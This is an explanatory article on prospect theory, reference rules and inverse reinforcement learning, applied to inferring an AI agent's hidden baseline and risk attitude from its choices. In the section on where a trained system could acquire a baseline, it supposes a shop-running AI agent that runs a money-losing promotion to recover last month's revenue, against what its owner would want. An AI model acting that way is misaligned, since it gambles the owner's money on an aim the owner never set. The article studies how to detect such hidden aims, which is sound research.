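# Inferring an AI agent's implicit reference points and risk attitudes from its behaviour

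## Reference points and attitudes to risk: the ideas needed

A reference point is the outcome level that an agent treats as neither a gain nor a loss. Psychologists and economists use the idea to explain why people take a sure thing in one situation and gamble in another, even when the stakes are the same. A trained AI system may also judge outcomes against a baseline. Its instructions rarely specify whether it does, where the baseline lies, or how the system should treat risk below it, so researchers have to infer these from the system's choices.

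The classic demonstration is a problem given to students in a classroom and reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). The US is preparing for a disease that will probably kill 600 people. Program A saves 200 of them for certain. Program B has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72 per cent chose A. A second group of 155 read the same story with the programs reworded. Under C, 400 people die. Under D, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that 600 do. Only 22 per cent chose C.

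But A and C are the same program, because if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. The wording alone moved the share of safe choices by 50 percentage points, and this difference is the wording gap. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people who read "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while people who read "die" tend to start from 600 people alive and count each death as a loss. They then avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses.

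This last pattern is the reflection effect, and it occurs without any rewording of the options. In their 1979 paper *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Four in five took the sure money. When the gains were changed to losses, 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent risk of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses more on average (3,200).

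### The value function

Prospect theory, the account that the two built on results like these, passes every outcome through a value function, which turns a gain or loss into subjective value:

v(x) = (x − r)^α when x is at or above r

v(x) = −λ(r − x)^α when x is below r

Here x is the outcome and r is the reference point, and value depends only on the difference between them. The curvature α sets how fast sensitivity falls as that difference grows. At α = 1, sensitivity is constant. When α is below 1, going from a $10 gain to a $20 gain matters more than going from $110 to $120, and the same is true of losses. Loss aversion, λ, multiplies the value of outcomes below r, so a loss weighs as much as an equal gain when λ = 1 and twice as much when λ = 2.

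The usual human values come from Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), which reports an experiment on only 25 graduate students, each of whom attended three one-hour sessions. The experiment measured certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that an agent finds as good as given gambles, by inferring them from the students' choices. A computer showed a gamble beside seven sure amounts, the student chose between the gamble and each amount, and a second, finer set of seven narrowed down the point where the student switched. For an even chance of winning $100 or nothing, the median certainty equivalent was $36. For an even chance of losing $100 or nothing, it was a loss of $42, so the typical student would rather gamble than accept a certain loss of $50.

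Tversky and Kahneman then fitted the equation to each student separately. The median α was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25.

Those numbers are for dollars, not lives, but they show how the disease problem works. Counting from 600 deaths, saving 200 people is worth 200^0.88, about 106, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the sure option has the higher value. Counting from 600 people alive, 400 certain deaths are worth about −439 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths about −418, so the gamble has the higher value. Only r differs between the two versions, and the preference reverses because the value function is curved. Loss aversion doesn't affect either choice, because λ applies only in the second version, where it multiplies both options and cancels.

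That arithmetic took the stated probabilities at face value, which people tend not to do. Probability weighting replaces a probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1 the weight equals the probability. The 1992 medians were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and at 0.61 a 1 per cent chance gets a weight of about 0.055 while a 90 per cent chance gets only 0.71. (For gambles with several outcomes, the 1992 version applies w to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of doing at least this well.)

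The weighting reverses the reflection effect at small probabilities, where people seek risk among gains and avoid it among losses. The median student valued a 5 per cent chance of winning $100 at $14, nearly three times its expected value, and found a 5 per cent chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $8 for certain. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full fourfold pattern, with this reversal at small probabilities and the reflection effect at larger ones. An experimenter who tested an agent only on small probabilities could wrongly conclude that it seeks risk among gains and avoids it among losses in general.

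Choices are also noisy. When the students met the same gambles again in a later session, the correlation between old and new answers averaged 0.55. A common way to model this is to let the probability of choosing option A over option B depend on how much more the agent values A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ[V(A) − V(B)]))

An option's overall value, V, is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its decision weight. The choice sensitivity θ sets how consistently the agent picks the option it values more. At θ = 0 it is equally likely to pick either option. An agent with θ near 0 will gamble about half the time, whether the outcomes are gains or losses and whatever its α and λ, so an estimate of risk attitude is of little use without some estimate of θ.

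### Loss aversion, risk aversion and the diminishing value of money

People often confuse these three. Risk aversion describes an agent's behaviour, which is to prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value. The term doesn't specify which of several possible causes produces this preference.

The oldest explanation is that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, usually assumes this. The assumption is enough to make someone prefer $100 for certain to an even chance of $0 or $200, an example from Collins's *Kahneman and Tversky’s “debatable” loss aversion assumption*. The agent considers only total wealth, with no reference point, so a person with $50,000 sees a $20 coin toss as an even chance of $50,020 or $49,980. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) called this picture psychologically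 unrealistic, since people normally think of small outcomes as gains and losses. It also underpredicts aversion to small bets. Any smooth utility curve is almost straight over so narrow a range, so the person should barely mind the toss. But the students in the 1992 study wanted a possible gain of $61 to accept an even chance of losing $25, and $202 to risk losing $100.

Loss aversion accounts for this with a kink in the value function at r. The kink only matters when a choice has outcomes on both sides of r, as another comparison from the 1992 experiment shows. The students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger prize. They set the prize at $112 to make the two gambles equally good, so they needed $62 of extra gain to make up for $30 of extra loss. A second version added $70 to every other outcome and let the students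 set the prize again, so that nobody could lose anything. (Adding the same amount to every outcome to see whether choices change is a translation test.) If the $70 had made no difference, the prize would have risen to $182. The students set it at $149, only $29 above the other gamble's top prize of $120. With every outcome above r, they gave about the same weight to a dollar less as to a dollar more.

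Yechiam (2018) separates loss aversion from the risk aversion of classical finance, which means avoiding options with high variance, whether the outcomes are gains or losses. A loss-averse agent with λ = 2.25 and no curvature or probability weighting turns down a coin toss to win $150 or lose $100, but is indifferent between $100 for sure and a coin toss for $200 or nothing.

### Reference rules

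All of this takes r as given, but prospect theory doesn't supply it. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, consider this a fundamental problem, because a theorist who is free to choose r has too much room to make the predictions fit. They quote the economist Harry Markowitz, who in 1952 wanted a formula for the level of wealth that people treat as customary and admitted, "But I do not have such a rule and formula."

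Markowitz lacked a reference rule, the rule by which an agent sets its reference point. The simplest candidate is the status quo, or what the agent has now. Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference Point Theory*, note that the main psychological theories of risky choice assume this rule. Someone who sells their own bike may well feel giving it up as a loss, but a bike shop owner presumably doesn't feel that way about every sale. For this reason, Collins, in *Reference dependence*, doubts that the rule describes much of economic life.

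The main alternative is to use a person's expectations as the reference point. A 5 per cent pay rise feels like a loss to someone who was counting on 10. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, formalised this by setting the reference point at the rational expectations a person held in the recent past. This introduces a circularity, which *Reference Dependence*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, illustrates with a job that might pay $50,000 or $100,000. What I expect depends on whether I take the job, and whether I take it depends on what I expect. Kőszegi and Rabin deal with this by requiring that the expectations be consistent with the choice they lead to.

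A goal can also serve as a reference point. In an example that Collins takes from Heath and colleagues, Sally and Trish each stop exhausted after 35 sit-ups. Sally is pleased because she was aiming for 31, while Trish, who was aiming for 39, is not pleased.

MaxMin, the cautious rule, sets the reference point at the best outcome the agent can be sure of getting from the options on offer. Suppose a courier can choose between two routes. One pays $100 or nothing at even odds, and the other pays $75 a quarter of the time and $25 otherwise. The worst results are $0 and $25, so the courier can guarantee $25 by taking the second route, and $25 is the MaxMin reference point. Baillon and colleagues also consider MinMax, the bold counterpart, which uses the lower of the two best results ($75 here), and a rule that uses the single most probable payoff.

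Another possible reference point is the result of doing nothing. *Choosing to Search*, a study of choice with a default option, raises the possibility that a default can trigger a sense of gain or loss. The result of doing nothing is often the same as the status quo, but not always. If a phone contract costs $30 a month now and will renew at $40 unless the customer acts, a rival offer at $35 is a loss relative to the current price but a gain relative to the renewal price.

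Two rules for setting the reference point can lead to opposite decisions on the same problem. Tversky and Kahneman describe a bettor who has lost $140 at the race track and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot that would win it all back. Measured from the bettor's present position, the bet offers a gain of $140 or a loss of $10. Measured from the start of the day, it offers a return to zero or a loss of $150. This example assumes fair odds, a one-in-15 chance of winning, with α = 0.88, λ = 2.25 and no probability weighting. Relative to the present position, the bet is worth about −11 and going home is worth 0, so the bettor goes home. Relative to the start of the day, the bet is worth about −173 and going home about −174, so the bettor takes the bet. Tversky and Kahneman cite the observation that long shots are most popular on the last race of the day.

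### Where a trained system could acquire a baseline

In machine learning, a reward function assigns a number to what a system does or brings about, and training adjusts the system to increase that number. Training produces a policy, which maps situations to actions or to probabilities of actions. A language model is a network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. In post-training, they train it further to follow instructions, using example answers and rewards, which may come from human ratings or automatic checks. The model acts as an agent when software uses its output to take actions, such as setting prices or sending emails.

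If such an agent is told to "maximise revenue", $110,000 is better than $100,000 and $100,000 is better than $90,000, but the instruction doesn't specify an amount below which a result counts as a loss. An agent that maximised expected revenue wouldn't need one, because adding $50,000 to every option would raise each expected value by $50,000 and leave the ranking of the options unchanged. But training may not have produced an agent that maximises expected revenue.

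The most obvious source of a reference point is the wording around the instruction. "Get revenue back to last year's $120,000" sets a goal that "build on our first $80,000" does not, and the person writing may not notice that they have made a choice. Training text is another source, because people wrote most of it and they write about pay cuts, comebacks and breaking even. They also write about prospect theory, so a model might reproduce the human answer to the disease problem from memory without having a reference point of its own.

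Training rewards could also give an agent a reference point, though less visibly. Suppose a reward function gives 1 if revenue passes $100,000 and 0 otherwise. For an agent at $90,000, a certain extra $5,000 brings no reward, while a 10 per cent chance of an extra $10,001 brings an average reward of 0.1. The reward function therefore favours gambling below the threshold, and a policy might keep gambling in tasks that have no threshold. Many training algorithms also subtract an average reward, called a baseline, from each result. In its standard form this only reduces noise and doesn't change the goal of training, so it isn't evidence of a reference point. Recent outcomes may also matter within a single task. After five days at $1,000, an agent could treat a day at $700 as a loss even though it adds to the total.

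The practical worry is that an agent running a shop will behave like the racetrack bettor. If revenue at the end of the month is $3,000 below last month's, the agent can accept the shortfall or pay for a promotion with a 20 per cent chance of closing the gap and an 80 per cent chance of widening it to $4,000. The promotion loses $200 on average, but 92 per cent of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents accepted the same gamble when the outcomes were losses. An owner who thinks of the month's revenue as money earned, without comparing it with last month's, would probably want the agent to skip the promotion.

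Human data can't show whether any AI system behaves like this, so the hypothesis has to be tested on AI systems. In one kind of experiment, researchers tell a model where the baseline is and measure how it treats risk on either side. In the other, they don't state the baseline and try to infer it from the model's choices. This is harder, partly because a shift in r and a bend in the value function can produce the same choices.

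## What choices can and cannot identify

Two choices about money show how an observer can mistake a bend in the value function for a shift in r. In the first, an agent can take $50 for sure or flip a fair coin for $100 or nothing (the $100 flip). In the second, the prize rises to $120 and the sure amount stays at $50 (the $120 flip). We assume for now that the agent has the usual human values, α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, and weights outcomes by their stated probabilities.

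If r is 0, the sure $50 is worth 50^0.88, or 31.3. The $100 flip is worth half of 100^0.88, or 28.8, so the agent takes the sure $50. The $120 flip is worth half of 120^0.88, or 33.8, so the agent takes the flip.

Under MaxMin, r is 50, because $50 is the most the agent can be sure of getting. Taking the $50 is worth 0. The $100 flip becomes an even chance of gaining 50 or losing 50, worth 0.5 × 31.3 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 31.3 = −19.5. Increasing the prize to $120 raises the gain to 70, but the flip is still worth 0.5 × 42.0 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 31.3 = −14.2, so the agent takes the sure $50 in both cases.

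If r is instead 100, perhaps because the agent's instructions mention a target of $100, the sure $50 falls 50 short and is worth −2.25 × 31.3 = −70.4. The $100 flip either hits the target or misses it by 100, so it is worth −0.5 × 2.25 × 57.5 = −64.7. Winning the $120 flip exceeds the target by 20, which adds half of 20^0.88 and brings the total to −57.8. Both flips are worth more than the sure $50, so the agent gambles both times.

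| Reference point | Sure $50 | $100 flip | $120 flip | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3 | 28.8 | 33.8 | sure, gamble |
| 50 (MaxMin) | 0 | −19.5 | −14.2 | sure, sure |
| 100 | −70.4 | −64.7 | −57.8 | gamble, gamble |

The observer has to infer α and λ from the same choices that are meant to reveal the reference point. If both were already known, two answers would be enough to tell these three agents apart. An agent with r at 0 and α = 0.5, for example, values money at its square root, so the sure $50 is worth 7.07 to it, the $100 flip 5.00 and the $120 flip 5.48. It takes the sure money both times, as the MaxMin agent does, even though nothing on offer is a loss to it. Baillon and colleagues raise the same problem with the human evidence, which is often consistent with several reference points.

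### Adding $200 to everything

The translation test separates these two agents. Suppose we add $200 to every outcome of the $120 flip, so the choice is between $250 for sure and an even chance of $320 or $200. The square-root agent values the sure amount at 15.81 and the gamble at 16.02, so it now gambles, because the square root curves less at higher amounts. The MaxMin agent's reference point rises to $250, the amount it can now be sure of, so the gamble is still a gain of $70 or a loss of $50. It still values the gamble at −14.2 and refuses it.

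The experimenter has to include the $200 in the payouts. If the experimenter hands it over beforehand, an agent that measures gains and losses from its current balance may include the gift in r and then answer as before, which would make it look like a MaxMin agent.

The test detects whether r moves with the outcomes. A fixed r is much harder to detect because, as Baillon and colleagues point out, reference dependence doesn't violate expected utility if the reference point is fixed and the agent doesn't distort probabilities. The value function is then a utility function with a kink at r. The choices of an agent with r fixed at 100 can still change when all the outcomes shift, though. It accepts the $100 flip, but when $200 is added to every outcome it takes the sure $250 (a value of 82.2, against 81.7 for the flip), because all the outcomes are now above r, where its value function is concave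 rather than convex.

The test also can't separate reference rules that give the same reference point. When one option is a sure amount between the gamble's two outcomes, MaxMin and MinMax both set r at that amount, so no number of such questions will tell them apart. A choice between two risky options can distinguish them, as the courier's two routes show. Under MaxMin (r = 25), the $100-or-nothing route is worth 3.2 and the steadier route 7.8, so the courier takes the steadier one. Under MinMax (r = 75), they are worth −41.8 and −52.8, so the courier takes the $100-or-nothing route.

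An agent can also ignore the shift without having a reference point. Suppose its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01x), where x is the payout in dollars. The sure $50 is then worth 0.393, the $100 flip 0.316 and the $120 flip 0.349, so the agent takes the sure $50 over either flip. If $200 is added to every payout in the choice between the sure $50 and the $120 flip, the sure amount is worth 0.918 and the gamble 0.912, so the agent still takes the sure amount. Adding 200 to x multiplies every e^(−0.01x) by e^(−2), about 0.135, which shrinks the gap between the options but can't change its sign.

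### Shrinking the stakes

An even chance of losing $1 or winning $1.40 distinguishes the exponential agent from the loss-averse and MaxMin agents. The exponential agent's utility curve is almost straight over such a small range, so the bet has an expected utility of about 0.002. Refusing has an expected utility of 0, so the agent accepts. The loss-averse agent measures outcomes from its present position and values the bet at 0.5 × 1.4^0.88 − 0.5 × 2.25 = −0.45, so it refuses. The MaxMin agent also refuses, because refusing guarantees that it ends up where it started.

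An exponential agent with a sharper curve could also refuse, but the 0.01 in its utility would have to rise to about 0.28. It would then absurdly turn down an even chance of losing $2.50 however large the prize, because its utility can't exceed a fixed ceiling. So if an agent refuses an even chance of losing $1 or winning $1.40 but accepts an even chance of losing $10 or winning $50, as the loss-averse agent does, no exponential utility fits both choices.

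Repeating the small bet at different levels can also locate a fixed r. Suppose an agent chooses between $50 for sure and an even chance of $49 or $51.40, then faces the same choice with all amounts raised by $50, and again with them raised by $100. The agent with r at 100 refuses the bet around $100, where the outcomes lie on both sides of r, but accepts it around $50 and $150. The MaxMin agent refuses every time because its r follows the sure amount.

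An agent that puts extra weight on bad outcomes also refuses every time. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) models risk aversion with measures of this kind, which are translation-invariant, meaning that adding an amount to every outcome raises every option's score by that amount. One such measure is the average of a gamble's mean and the mean of its worst half. The $120 flip scores 30 against 50, and after the shift it scores 230 against 250. The $1 bet scores −0.40. This agent has no reference point, yet it gives the same answer as the MaxMin agent to every one of these questions.

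What gives the MaxMin agent away is that the value it puts on an option depends on what else is available. Take three options:

- A: an even chance of $115 or nothing
- B: a one-in-four chance of $75, otherwise $25
- C: $31 for sure

Between A and B, r is 25 and the MaxMin agent prefers B (7.8 against 7.1). Between B and C, r is 31 and it prefers C (0 against −1.2). Between A and C, r is 31 and it prefers A (1.6 against 0). Its preferences form a cycle, with B over A, C over B and A over C. An agent that scores each option separately can't have cyclic preferences, whether it uses a utility function, a risk measure or a fixed reference point. The risk measure above, for example, ranks B first, then C, then A. A cycle doesn't prove that an agent uses MaxMin, since it might compare its options in some other way. Because the margins here are so small, a noisy agent would also have to make each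 choice many times before a cycle showed up.

### Loss aversion and choice sensitivity

All of these agents chose without error. Real ones don't, and noise makes λ in particular harder to pin down.

As in the disease problem, λ has no effect when every outcome is a gain, and it does not change the ranking of the options when every outcome is a loss. But among losses, λ multiplies the difference in value between two options, and the probability of choosing one depends on θ times that difference. So λ affects how consistent the choices look, but only through the product θ × λ.

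For example, suppose an agent with r = 0 must choose between losing $50 for sure and an even chance of losing $100 or nothing. With λ = 2.25 and θ = 0.1, the gamble is better by 5.6 and the agent takes it 64 per cent of the time. With λ = 1 and θ = 0.225, the gamble is better by only 2.5, but the agent picks the better option more consistently for a given difference in value, so it again takes the gamble 64 per cent of the time. Both pairs of parameters predict the same probabilities for all choices that involve only losses, so observing more of these choices cannot show which pair is correct.

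Answers to questions about gains depend on θ but not λ. Dividing the estimate from questions about losses by the estimate from questions about gains gives λ only if the agent is equally consistent in both sets. If it is merely more careful with losses, the extra consistency will be counted as loss aversion.

Choices that mix gains and losses are the safer source. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, use mixed gambles alongside gain-only and loss-only ones. But a single mixed gamble can't separate loss aversion (λ) from choice sensitivity (θ). Suppose an agent is repeatedly offered an even chance of losing $50 or winning $120, and accepts one time in five. That fits both λ = 2.25 with θ close to 1 and λ = 3 with θ close to 0.11. Raising the prize to $200 distinguishes the two, because the agent with λ = 2.25 would accept practically every time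 and the one with λ = 3 about 65 per cent of the time.

Too little noise is also a problem. If the agent always refuses the $120 prize and always accepts the $200 one, λ could be anything from about 2.2 to 3.4 (with α at 0.88), and only prizes between those two can narrow the range. In Marks and Vollberg's stock-trading task, two language models picked the option with the higher expected value at least 99 per cent of the time in most conditions. Marks and Vollberg's estimate of λ for this task comes from the one condition in which choices varied appreciably.

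### Rewards that arrive over many steps

The cases so far involve one choice and one payout. In a sequential task, the agent collects a reward at each step, and the natural version of the translation test adds a constant to every reward.

If every episode has the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step makes no difference to an agent that maximises expected total reward, because every total changes by the same amount. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat this ambiguity as harmless because the order of preference doesn't change. They are right for a risk-neutral agent. But if an agent has a reference point, the level of its rewards matters, and the observer wants to know that level.

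When episodes vary in length, adding a constant to every reward can change even a risk-neutral agent's behaviour, because a positive constant favours longer episodes and a negative one favours shorter episodes. Suppose a customer-service agent can close a ticket in two messages at a reward of 3 each, or in five messages at a reward of 1 each. The short conversation has the higher return, 6 against 5. Adding 1 to every reward gives the long one the higher return, 10 against 8, while subtracting 1 increases the short one's advantage, to 4 against 0. An experimenter who ran the translation test on this agent could easily mistake its longer conversations for a sign of a reference point. Padding every episode to five steps, with a reward of 0 for waiting after the ticket closes, prevents this. Adding 1 to every reward then raises both returns by 5, to 11 and 10, so the short conversation still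 has the higher return.

The observer also has to decide whether the agent measures each reward or the total against r. An agent with r at 0, λ = 2.25 and no curvature might have to choose between the reward sequences (3, −2) and (0, 0). If it measures the total, (3, −2) is a gain of 1, so it chooses that sequence. If it measures each reward, (3, −2) is worth 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, so it chooses (0, 0). Adding 2 to every reward removes the losses, and the agent then chooses (5, 0) over (2, 2) either way, so in this example the shift changes its choice only if it measures each reward.

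### Goals and biases

Every test above compared a short list of candidate agents. Armstrong and Mindermann consider inference without such a list. They split an agent into a reward function, which represents its goals, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

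Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. They also apply an earlier result to show that, whatever someone does on behalf of an agent whose reward function is unknown, the shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help rule out silly ones, such as a planner that ignores its goals. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that explains the policy also generates it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But several silly pairs have programs hardly any longer than that. One is the planner that ignores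 its goals, with a reward of zero for everything. Another is a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does.

Reversing both the sign of the reward function and the planner gives the same policy, in a program of about the same length. Measured by program length, an agent that likes money and chooses well is therefore about as simple as one that hates money and chooses as badly as possible.

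Program length depends on the programming language, so the results need a "reasonable" one. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that sensible explanations are more complex than silly ones. The sign reversal doesn't depend on that conjecture.

The result applies to the shop agent that runs a losing promotion to get back to last month's revenue. The agent may be aiming for revenue but have a bias, with r at last month's figure, or it may be aiming to match last month's figure and planning well. Both explanations fit the behaviour, but they call for different repairs. Watching the agent in more shops won't show which explanation is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who knows the whole policy and can predict every action.

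### Which rewards behaviour leaves undetermined

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes how much remains undetermined about the reward function even when the observer assumes a planner and has unlimited data. If the agent maximises expected return with a known kind of noise, its policy determines the reward function except for two kinds of change.

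One is potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add δΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where δ is the discount rate, the factor that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. After discounting, the amount added for entering a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it, so the change favours no course of action over another. Giving every state the same potential adds the same constant to every reward, which is the harmless shift described earlier. Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be 0 in any state where an episode ends, which rules out the constant shift in tasks that can end, consistent with the customer-service example. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the same limit on what choices can identify to earlier work in econometrics, and the limit holds however rich the data.

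The other change matters more for risk. If an action can lead to several states, the observer can move reward between those states as long as the average stays the same. The typical student in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment valued an even chance of $100 or nothing at $36. An observer who assumes that the student maximises expected reward could explain this with a reward of 72 for winning and 0 for losing, or with a reward of 36 for either outcome. The two explanations are equivalent in the experiment, but if the chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, the first predicts a value of 64.8 and the second still predicts 36. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the odds in a new environment differ from the old ones, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply anything about the new behaviour.

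Noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones. If an agent compares two sequences of events and always picks the better one, the observer learns only their order. If it picks the better one 60 per cent of the time in one pair and 95 per cent in another, the observer also learns that the gap in value is wider in the second pair. This inference holds only if the noise has the assumed form, which is the same weakness as in the estimates of λ. Choices between lotteries over sequences reveal the relative size of the gaps even when the choices contain no noise. They do not identify the zero point or the unit of the return or, as before, any shaping that leaves the order of the lotteries unchanged.

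### How much assumptions and varied environments help

Armstrong and Mindermann still see "no reason for despair" about inference, since people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. An observer of an AI system can make such assumptions too, but needs to work out how much each one helps.

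Once the planner is settled, data from varied environments can do much to reduce the remaining ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues expect such data to help, and Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, find that it does when the unknown is an agent's attitude to risk. The translation test is a small example. Cheng and colleagues prove that randomly designed questions will eventually identify an agent's risk aversion, and in their simulations questions chosen to separate the remaining candidates do so much faster. But the proof assumes a finite list of candidates that includes the truth. If the list contained only their risk measures, the procedure could select one of them for a MaxMin agent without ever testing for a reference point.

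Other assumptions fix the zero point. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a result by van der Laan and colleagues that an observer can identify the reward function exactly if they know a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. "Doing nothing earns nothing" is one such assumption. It's natural for a shop, but it sets the zero of the reward function, and the agent may still count anything less than last month's revenue as a loss.

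The most important assumption about reference points is that r follows some rule. *Reference Dependence and Random Attention* (Kovach and Suleymanov, 2021) models an agent whose reference point is one of the available options. The agent always notices the reference point, may or may not notice the other options, and picks the best of what it has noticed. If the observer can see the reference point, the model makes testable predictions and the agent's choices reveal its preferences. If the observer can't see it and no rule restricts how it varies, the model fits every possible pattern of choice. For example, if an agent picks A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, the observer can always claim that A was the reference point 70 per cent of the time, B was the reference point the rest of the time, and the agent never noticed anything else.

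Kovach and Suleymanov add that their model makes predictions again once the observer restricts how the reference point changes from one set of options to another. Their model is about attention and contains no loss aversion, but Baillon and colleagues object to an unrestricted reference point in prospect theory on similar grounds. Studies that estimate reference points therefore restrict them heavily. A model in *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), adapted from Baillon and colleagues' experiment, allows each person one of six reference rules, a single α for gains and losses, a single λ, one probability-weighting curve and one level of choice precision. If someone follows a rule outside these six, the procedure still assigns them whichever of the six fits best.

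Assumptions about beliefs are easy to overlook. An agent that only wants as much money as possible, but believes it has just a 40 per cent chance of winning a coin flip, will refuse the $100 flip, the $120 flip, the version with $200 added and the $1 bet. Swapping heads and tails will reveal this belief if the agent thinks heads is less likely, but not if it expects to lose whichever side it has. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how well an agent's actions can be predicted when the environment changes, given that behaviour only partly reveals the agent's model of the world.

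Data can at least show that some assumptions are wrong. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver who doesn't notice everything on the road. The researchers tried to explain the driving without assuming limited attention. They added unknown rewards to the known penalties for hitting cones and parked cars and the known incentive to reach the goal, and fitted the driver's noise and discount rate. In one simple scenario, no combination reproduced the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that some planner and reward function would fit, but none did within the limits the researchers had set.

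That study assumes the driver's basic goals are known and attributes any behaviour they don't explain to bias. An experimenter makes the same assumption by telling a language model to earn as much as possible and then interpreting every departure from the highest expected value as an attitude to risk. The assumption is wrong if training has given the model some other aim, such as giving answers that sound prudent.

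## How reference points have been recovered from people's choices

Baillon and colleagues, who wanted to find out which reference rule each person follows, also had to assume what their subjects wanted. They assumed it was money, which is easier to accept for people offered up to a week's salary than for a language model.

The obstacle is that theories with different reference rules usually differ in other ways too. Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, for example, includes a value for money itself and leaves out probability weighting, while prospect theory does the opposite. If one theory fits the data better, its reference rule may have nothing to do with it. Baillon and colleagues therefore put every rule into the same formula:

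value of an option = its expected payoff + its prospect-theory value relative to r

The rules differ only in r. The formula includes the expected payoff because some rules give each option its own reference point. Someone who compares a sure $1 with an expectation of $1, and a sure $1,000 with an expectation of $1,000, feels no gain from either. Without the expected payoff term, they wouldn't care which amount they got.

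Four of the six candidate rules (the status quo, MaxMin, MinMax and the most probable payoff) set a single reference point r for the whole choice. A fifth measures each option against its own expected value. The last, from Kőszegi and Rabin, uses the option itself as the reference point, so it compares each outcome with every outcome that option could have produced. An even chance of $100 or nothing then becomes a 25 per cent chance of gaining $100 (winning when you might have got nothing), a 25 per cent chance of losing $100, and a 50 per cent chance of no change.

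One question in the experiment offered 100 Moldovan lei for sure, or a gamble with a 55 per cent chance of 186 lei and a 45 per cent chance of 13. With α = 0.88, λ = 2.25 and no probability weighting, the formula gives these values:

| Reference rule | r for the sure amount | r for the gamble | Value of sure amount | Value of gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 157.5 | 167.1 |
| MaxMin, MinMax or most probable payoff | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84.3 |
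| Expected value | 100 | 108.15 | 100 | 77.8 |
| The option itself | 100 | 13 or 186 | 100 | 79.3 |

Only the status quo agent gambles, so the question can't distinguish between the other five rules. Baillon and colleagues needed other questions to do that. In 62 of their 70 questions, either both options were risky or one was clearly better.

To choose the questions, the researchers generated every possible choice on a grid of payoffs and probabilities and sorted the choices into groups, such as those where both options had the same worst payoff. Within each group, they used a computer search to pick the least correlated set of questions, since two similar questions reveal little more than one. The options in each question had similar expected values, so few answers were obvious. Every payoff was above zero, so nobody could lose money. Every payoff therefore counts as a gain under the status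 quo rule, while some count as losses under the other rules.

### The experiment in Moldova

The subjects were 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova, who each spent about half an hour on the 70 choices. Each received 50 lei (about $4) for taking part and had a one-in-three chance of playing out one of their choices for real. Those who did won 330 lei on average, more than half the average weekly wage.

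The participants' answers were noisy. Five questions appeared twice, and participants gave the same answer both times in only 69 per cent of cases. In two other questions, one option was better by any standard, yet 31 participants chose the worse one at least once.

Seventy noisy answers are not many for estimating one person's reference rule, curvature, loss aversion, probability weighting and choice sensitivity, so Baillon and colleagues used a Bayesian hierarchical model. It estimates these separately for each person but assumes that people resemble one another to some degree. For each rule and each plausible set of parameters, the model calculates how probable the person's 70 answers would be, then combines this with an estimate of how common each rule is in the group. For example, suppose someone's answers are three times as probable under MaxMin as under the status quo rule, the two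 rules are equally common, and the answers rule out the other four. The model then gives a 75 per cent probability that this person uses MaxMin.

The model estimates each person's parameters in a similar way. If someone's answers are erratic, it moves that person's estimates closer to the group average. This helps most with λ, which is hard to estimate from one person's choices. Baillon and colleagues also gave each person a single α for gains and losses, because using separate values can badly bias the estimate of λ.

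### Which rules people used

The most common reference points were the status quo and MaxMin, each used by an estimated 30 per cent of subjects. An estimated 20 per cent used the option itself, 10 per cent MinMax, 6 per cent expected value and 1 per cent the most probable payoff. The uncertainty on each of the three largest shares is about 6 percentage points.

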